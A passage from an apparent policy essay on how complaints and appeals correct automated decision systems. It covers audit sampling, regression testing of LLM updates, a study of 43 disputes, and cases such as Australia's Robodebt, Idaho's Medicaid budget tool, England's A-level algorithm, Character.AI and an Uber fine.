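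*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was and how many people it covered. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, the upper limit on the rate of wrong refusals rises from 2% to 4% for a sample of 150 refusals. If only 40 of the 150 people are seasonal workers, the limit for seasonal workers is 7.5%. The auditor also has to sample payments, because a model that paid everyone would produce no wrong refusals.

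### When the model changes again

A clean audit is evidence about only one version of the model, which the vendor will eventually replace. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates to small open-weight models that raised average accuracy. In one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of those. They looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict which answers would break. None worked best for every task and update, so the agency can't skip retesting the old cases just because the average score improved.

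The contested claims should therefore become a permanent *regression test*, a fixed set of cases that the agency reruns on every new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends rerunning such a set after changes to the instructions or the underlying documents, and checking whether the outputs break any rules rather than whether their wording is identical. Rerunning the set on a regular schedule also helps. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from one model passed every test one day and failed a test the next, possibly because the vendor had made an unannounced change.

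The agency should also keep its instruction to average earnings over twelve months, even if the retrained model no longer seems to need it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance worsened in 22.9% of cases after an update. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state.

The agency could reopen the fault if three or more appeals with the same cause are upheld in a month. This will happen by chance in about 7% of months if 10 errors remain, and in about 89% if 50 remain. The agency should also reopen the fault if any regression test fails, without waiting for an appeal.

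### Measuring the whole loop

All of this concerns one correction. The agency can also use broader measures of how well complaints lead to corrections, but each can mislead.

| Measure | What it should show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first complaint to system correction | How long a known fault keeps harming people | It leaves out faults nobody has corrected, and rewards quick blocks over lasting repairs |
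| Share of upheld complaints that led to a change | Whether review affects the system | It rises if reviewers uphold fewer complaints, or if trivial changes count |
| Recurrence, the share of corrected faults that return within a year | Whether corrections last | It falls if staff record a returning fault as a new one, or if nobody looks |
| Errors found by complaint, divided by errors estimated from an audit | How much of the problem complaints reach | It rises if the auditor misses errors, and small samples make it uncertain |

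If the agency corrects three faults in 30 days each and leaves a fourth open for 400 days, its average correction time is still 30 days, because the average leaves out open faults. The agency should publish the age of every open fault beside the average. The share of complaints that led to a changed rule or model shouldn't be 100%, because some complaints, such as one about a mistyped income, only require correcting a record.

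Before the fix, people complained about 10% of the 800 wrong refusals each month. Afterwards, 110 wrong refusals a month remain, including the 100 that never involved irregular income, and people complain about roughly 11 of them. The complaint rate is still 10%, although wrong refusals have fallen by 86%. The agency therefore needs to publish the estimated number of wrong refusals as well as the complaint rate.

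Someone outside the agency should choose the audit sample and calculate these figures, because the agency's managers will want them to look good. A change should count only after tests on the live system confirm it, because public bodies have sometimes failed to make even court-ordered changes.

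## What happened when people contested real systems

Real institutions have mostly resisted objections, at least at first, unlike the benefits agency in the running example, which cooperates once it learns of a fault. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes over AI and automated systems, from school grades to facial recognition, and recorded who objected, how the institution responded and what changed.

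### How 43 disputes ended

The researchers took candidate cases from press reports, the AI Incident Database, and two earlier studies of AI harms and of institutions' decisions to stop using algorithms. After removing duplicates, they had 87. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable institution, and left out manifestos, academic criticism and general online discussion. They stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new about the actors, responses or outcomes.

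One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by finding more sources. The study sorts outcomes into four levels. The numbers below are counts of the codes in its list of cases, and a case can have more than one code.

| Level | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | People got compensation, or got back what they had lost | 7 |
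| System | The institution repaired the system | 5 |
| System | The institution withdrew the system or the disputed feature | 16 |
| Structural | Laws, policies or services changed more widely | 15 |
| Minimal or unresolved | Nothing changed, or the institution made only a gesture | 6 |
| Minimal or unresolved | At least part of the dispute was still going on | 16 |

In 30 of the 43 cases something changed, and in 21 the institution repaired or withdrew the system. Only five of those 21 also brought a remedy for individuals. All seven individual remedies came with a change to the system or to wider policy. One would expect the reverse from laws that mostly secure the correction of individual cases.

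The way the researchers found their cases probably explains this. Newspapers don't report on a freelancer who quietly wins her appeal while the model goes on refusing other people. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources favour publicised disputes. Taking cases from research on discontinued algorithms probably also raised the number of withdrawals. The figure of 21 out of 43 therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary complaint corrects a system.

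The study's coding also sometimes overstates what challenges achieved. It lists Idaho's tool for setting care budgets as abandoned, although the state was still using it in 2025. It lists a wage dispute at McDonald's as ending in compensation, but the study's own summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

Nearly all of the 43 disputes involved an organisation or a regulator, and affected individuals acted alone in only two. One was a lawsuit over voice recordings at McDonald's drive-throughs, which was dismissed. The other began when Air Canada refused to honour a fare adjustment that its chatbot had promised a customer. He complained to a tribunal in British Columbia in 2023, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered compensation in 2024, and Air Canada then updated the chatbot. Of all the disputes, this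 is the closest to a case in which one person's upheld complaint corrected a system.

### Six ways to resist

The study groups institutions' responses into six kinds. The last column below lists the step each kind mainly obstructs on the path from notice to check.

| Response | Cases | Example | Step obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the system | 20 | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called the A-level grading algorithm "robust" | Decision |
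| Secrecy | 16 | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | Notice and review |
| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | An executive at a US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | Pattern |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that only employers made hiring decisions | Objection |
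| Restricting challenges | 9 | Arkansas argued that people had to exhaust its internal procedures before going to court | Review |
| Concession and delay | 6 | Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice in the meantime | Change |

The figure for concession and delay is probably too low. The study's text describes Arkansas making exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit, but its list of cases doesn't record this. The figure also includes one case with a code the study doesn't explain.

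Keeping an algorithm secret tends to delay challenges to it, even when the secrecy eventually fails. Teachers in Houston sued their school district in 2014 over an algorithm that scored their performance, and the district answered that the method was proprietary. Three years later, it agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't challenge them. The insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what plaintiffs could learn about an algorithm they blame for refusals of care, and a judge rejected the attempt in September 2025, almost two years into the case. The plaintiffs in both cases had lawyers, and someone appealing alone would probably have given up when told the algorithm was a trade secret.

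An institution is sometimes right to defend its system. New Zealand's health service ordered its surgical waiting lists using a score that included ethnicity among other factors. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it after political and public criticism. The study counts this as a withdrawal like the others, so its outcomes measure whether an institution gave way, not whether it corrected an error.

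### Why some disputes moved faster

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected the results:

- **Attribution.** People did better when the harm was concrete and they could trace it to one institution's decision.
- **Coalitions and publicity.** Campaign groups and press coverage made it more costly for an institution to do nothing.
- **Cost and alternatives.** Institutions gave way sooner when they had something else to use.
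- **Enforcement.** Someone needed the power to make the institution comply.
- **Framing.** A dispute about one person tended to produce a remedy for one person, while linking several cases could expose a wider fault.

Strength in one factor didn't make up for weakness in another. Authors sued Anthropic under US copyright law over pirated books in its training data, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets. European authorities fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, a total of €95.7 million, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU. Both disputes involved well-documented harm and active coalitions, but only the authors had a court that could enforce the result.

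The factor that mattered also changed during a dispute. Early on, people needed to show who had caused the harm, and after they won, they needed enforcement.

These factors come from the same 43 cases they are meant to explain, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as results. Australia's Robodebt scheme and a recent fine on Uber weren't in the sample, so they offer a small outside check.

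### Robodebt and the rulings that didn't spread

From 2015 to late 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. These dates come from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), an openly partisan outlet. The scheme estimated a person's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual earnings from tax office data.

Suppose a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would show $13,000 of undeclared income while she was on benefits. Averaging over twelve months is correct in the invented benefits example because the rules require it, but it was not correct under Australian law. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the method as used was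 inaccurate and unlawful.

Claimants who appealed their Robodebt debts could get them set aside. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in a later government said the tribunal had rejected income averaging in 424 cases. The scheme continued for more than two years after Carney's first decision.

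One reason was that the rulings stayed private. The Canberra Times reports from the commission's findings that they would have become public if the government had appealed to the tribunal's second tier. The government kept losing but didn't appeal, so it avoided the publicity. A claimant with the same kind of debt therefore had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

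The department also applied each ruling only to the case it decided. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging. Each time it lost, it cancelled one debt, which cost much less than stopping the scheme.

The rulings also didn't reliably reach the people responsible for appeals. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she hadn't read a key decision. The New Daily (2023) quotes her as saying that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. But 424 rulings over the life of the scheme is only about two a week, so one staff member could have read every ruling on averaging if someone had recorded the reason for each loss.

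Better records might not have been enough, because the government had been warned before the scheme started. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the proposed averaging was inconsistent with the law. The correction process failed at the decision step. The tribunal had found the error, and the government could have corrected it by stopping the calculation, without retraining a model.

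Before it stopped, Robodebt wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. That is about 900 people for every ruling against income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including several to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. The Australian Government counts 56 recommendations and has accepted all of them, at least in principle.

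### Fourteen years in Idaho

In Idaho, people who objected to a Medicaid budget tool won a ruling against the whole system, but then couldn't get the replacement built. K.W. v. Armstrong concerns adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community with Medicaid-funded support. The state used the tool to calculate each person's annual budget, and many budgets fell.

| Date | Event |
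|---|---|
| January 2012 | Recipients sue, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| March 2016 | The court finds the tool unreliable and arbitrary, and the notices inadequate |
| January 2017 | The court approves a settlement that requires a new tool, with 2019 as the goal |
| December 2020 | The court sets a deadline of June 2022, which the state misses |
| August 2023 | The court rules that the manual for the planned replacement can't stay secret |
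| November 2024 | The court appoints a special master to help the two sides finish the work |
| March 2025 | The court finds the state in contempt |
| January 2026 | The state describes itself as back at "square one" |

Two years after the settlement, the state asked for more time to respond to a motion to enforce it, and for permission to question the people representing the class. When the recipients later asked the court to hold the state in contempt, the state objected that they hadn't followed the agreed procedure for disputes. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) records their reply that the two sides had discussed no issue more extensively in 12 years.

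The replacement tool failed because the user's manual for the assessment it relied on, the Supports Intensity Scale, was kept secret. The state was willing to give recipients the manual, but the scale's publisher refused. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reports that the state had to disclose the manual to people who asked for it in budget appeals, or find another vendor. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to choose another tool. By the ACLU of Idaho's count, 20 states and the District of Columbia use the same scale, so the ruling could matter well beyond Idaho.

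The judge didn't blame all of this on bad faith. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) calls the contempt finding a close call. The state had chosen the scale after a working group, which included the recipients' lawyers, compared three tools. It seems nobody had asked whether the manual could be made public. The state's mistake came later, after federal officials told it that extra funding would require running the old and new tools side by side for a time. It decided on its own to wait, without looking for money to run both or asking the court to move the deadline.

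As a mild penalty, the state had to pay the recipients' lawyers for one year of monitoring. The judge refused to change the interim rules because he thought that would further delay the new tool. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements of this kind.

The recipients have some protection in the meantime. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011. Contesting has therefore worked fairly well to correct individual cases but has failed to correct the system.

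But the delay has caused other problems. In 2022, the legislature approved extra money for the companies that provide the care, partly to accompany the new tool. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) suggests removing the part of this money tied to the settlement, because the tool never arrived. News From The States reports that lawmakers then cut these payments by $21.8 million for the year starting in July 2026, and that one provider warned of closures. So a recipient who keeps her full budget can still have trouble finding someone to provide the care.

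In September 2025 Idaho was still comparing three assessment tools. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025) describes plans for disabled adults and parents to rate them. This time the state could avoid some trouble by asking each publisher about its manual before choosing a tool.

### Two quick changes

When the pandemic stopped England's 2020 A-level exams, which decide many university places, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had estimated, and state schools suffered more than others. Students protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government withdrew the algorithm and used the teachers' estimates.

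According to Pi and colleagues, this happened quickly because the harm was immediate, everyone knew which institution had caused it, and a replacement already existed. Students also all received their results at the same time, so the pattern was public before any reviewer had looked at a file. Benefits claimants don't have this advantage because they get their letters one by one.

The government changed everyone's grades at once, so students didn't have to appeal individually. It didn't fix the algorithm, and teachers' estimates can also contain errors.

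Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company. More families sued in December, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech and not a product, but in 2025 a judge rejected parts of its motion to dismiss the case. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November.

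The restriction came roughly a year after the first lawsuit, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Public interest groups had coordinated several similar lawsuits, which made the harm look like a recurring risk rather than a single case. The company's incentives may have influenced its decision more than the strength of any one claim.

This changed the policy on who may use the service, supported by age checks. It could protect many children quickly, including those whose parents would never sue. But it didn't require the company to find out what in the model's behaviour was dangerous, and a vulnerable adult or a child who gets past the age check may encounter the same behaviour.

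### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, after 171 complaints. Its French counterpart, CNIL, announced the fine on 24 August 2026. The dispute began in 2020, when a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a collective complaint for the drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The law firm Taylor Wessing dates the start of the Dutch investigation to April 2021.

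The complaint led to three fines. The first, €10 million in 2023, was for failing to inform drivers. The second, €290 million in 2024, was for sending their data outside the EU. The third was for the automated deactivations, which the authority found were permanent for some drivers with low ratings.

Uber disputes part of this. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says it never automated permanent removals and plans to appeal. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the authority hasn't published a total, and neither side has published the full decision.

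Uber seems to have changed its system long before the fine. It told Just Auto that the policies in question were "discontinued years ago" and that its safeguards now include human review and a right to appeal. Sterling dates the incidents to 2018–2022. If the practices ended in 2022, they ended about two years after the complaint, and the fine came four years after that. Without the full decision, it is hard to know whether the complaint caused the change.

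By Uber's account, the company corrected the problem with a new procedure around the software, not a new way of detecting fraud. No one has published an audit of the human reviewers. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action to seek money for them.

### Where each loop broke or closed

| Step | Robodebt | Idaho | A-levels | Character.AI | Uber |
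|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Debt notices | Inadequate notices and a secret formula | Everyone saw their grades | Families learned of the chats, in some cases after serious harm | Too little information, the authority found |
| Objection | Individual appeals | Class action | Protests and legal threats | Coordinated lawsuits | Collective complaint |
| Review | 424 rulings against averaging | Tool found arbitrary in 2016 | None before withdrawal | No final ruling before the change | Violations found in 2026 |
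| Pattern | Available, but officials didn't act on it | Established in court | Obvious within days | Suggested by similar lawsuits | Shown by the joint complaint |
| Decision | **Broke:** the department carried on | Settlement in 2017 | Withdraw the algorithm | Restrict minors' access | Uber says it ended the practices |
| Change | Averaging stopped in late 2019 | **Broke:** no new tool by January 2026 | **Closed** within days | **Partly closed** after about a year | **Probably closed**, by adding human review |
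| Check | Royal commission, after the scheme had ended | Court and special master | Parliamentary inquiry | No public check reported | No public audit reported |

The two slowest disputes, in Australia and Idaho, had the most thorough reviews, while the two fastest had hardly any. The reviews in Australia and Idaho established what was wrong, but nobody could force a quick change. In the fast disputes, the government and Character.AI responded to publicity. Review is still useful because a freelancer with a wrongly refused claim is unlikely to attract that publicity.

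None of the accounts of these five disputes describes anyone retraining a model. The institutions stopped using a calculation, withdrew an algorithm, restricted access or said they had added people. Most of the systems were simpler than a language model. These cases are therefore evidence about how institutions respond to pressure, but they provide little evidence about whether training on upheld complaints can improve a model.

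### Whether appeals prop up bad systems

Ben Green objects that an agency can use human oversight to defend a faulty algorithm. The same objection applies to appeals. If everyone who is wrongly refused can appeal, the agency can present the errors as manageable, while the people most able to cause trouble get their money and the rest stay quiet. Robodebt worked much like this: the department cancelled the debts of people who won and kept collecting from everyone else. Arkansas went further, citing its internal procedures to argue that a dispute over home-care hours should stay out of court.

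Arkansas also supports the opposite view. The state's new scoring tool had sharply reduced care for nearly half of recipients, while officials pointed to those who had gained hours. When recipients sued, the state had to disclose documents showing that the algorithm gave too few hours and failed to account for certain conditions. Without a formal challenge, the recipients would have had little chance of seeing that evidence. The state replaced the tool in 2019, and a 2023 settlement required it to pay damages and explain future reductions in detail.

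In Idaho and Houston, the lack of a fair way to object was itself a reason to act against the system. A judge doesn't need to understand a formula to see that people can't challenge it if it's secret. Better appeals might have helped those tools survive, which could support the critics' view. But Idaho's court also found the tool arbitrary, and a fair appeal would have exposed that problem sooner.

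Refusing to use a bad appeals channel also hurts people who have already been harmed. If people had boycotted the Australian tribunal, 424 of them would have been left with debts that it rejected in whole or in part, and the later inquiry would have had less evidence. I think the critics are right about appeals whose results stay with the agency, but not about those whose results become public.

The benefits agency could publish every upheld appeal with the reviewer's reason but without the claimant's name. A stronger rule would require the agency, after perhaps three upheld appeals on the same ground, to challenge the reasoning in a higher court or apply it to everyone in the same position. Carney's five decisions would have forced the Australian government to make that choice in 2017. The agency should also have to suspend similar refusals until the higher court rules, so that it can't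 save money by prolonging the case.
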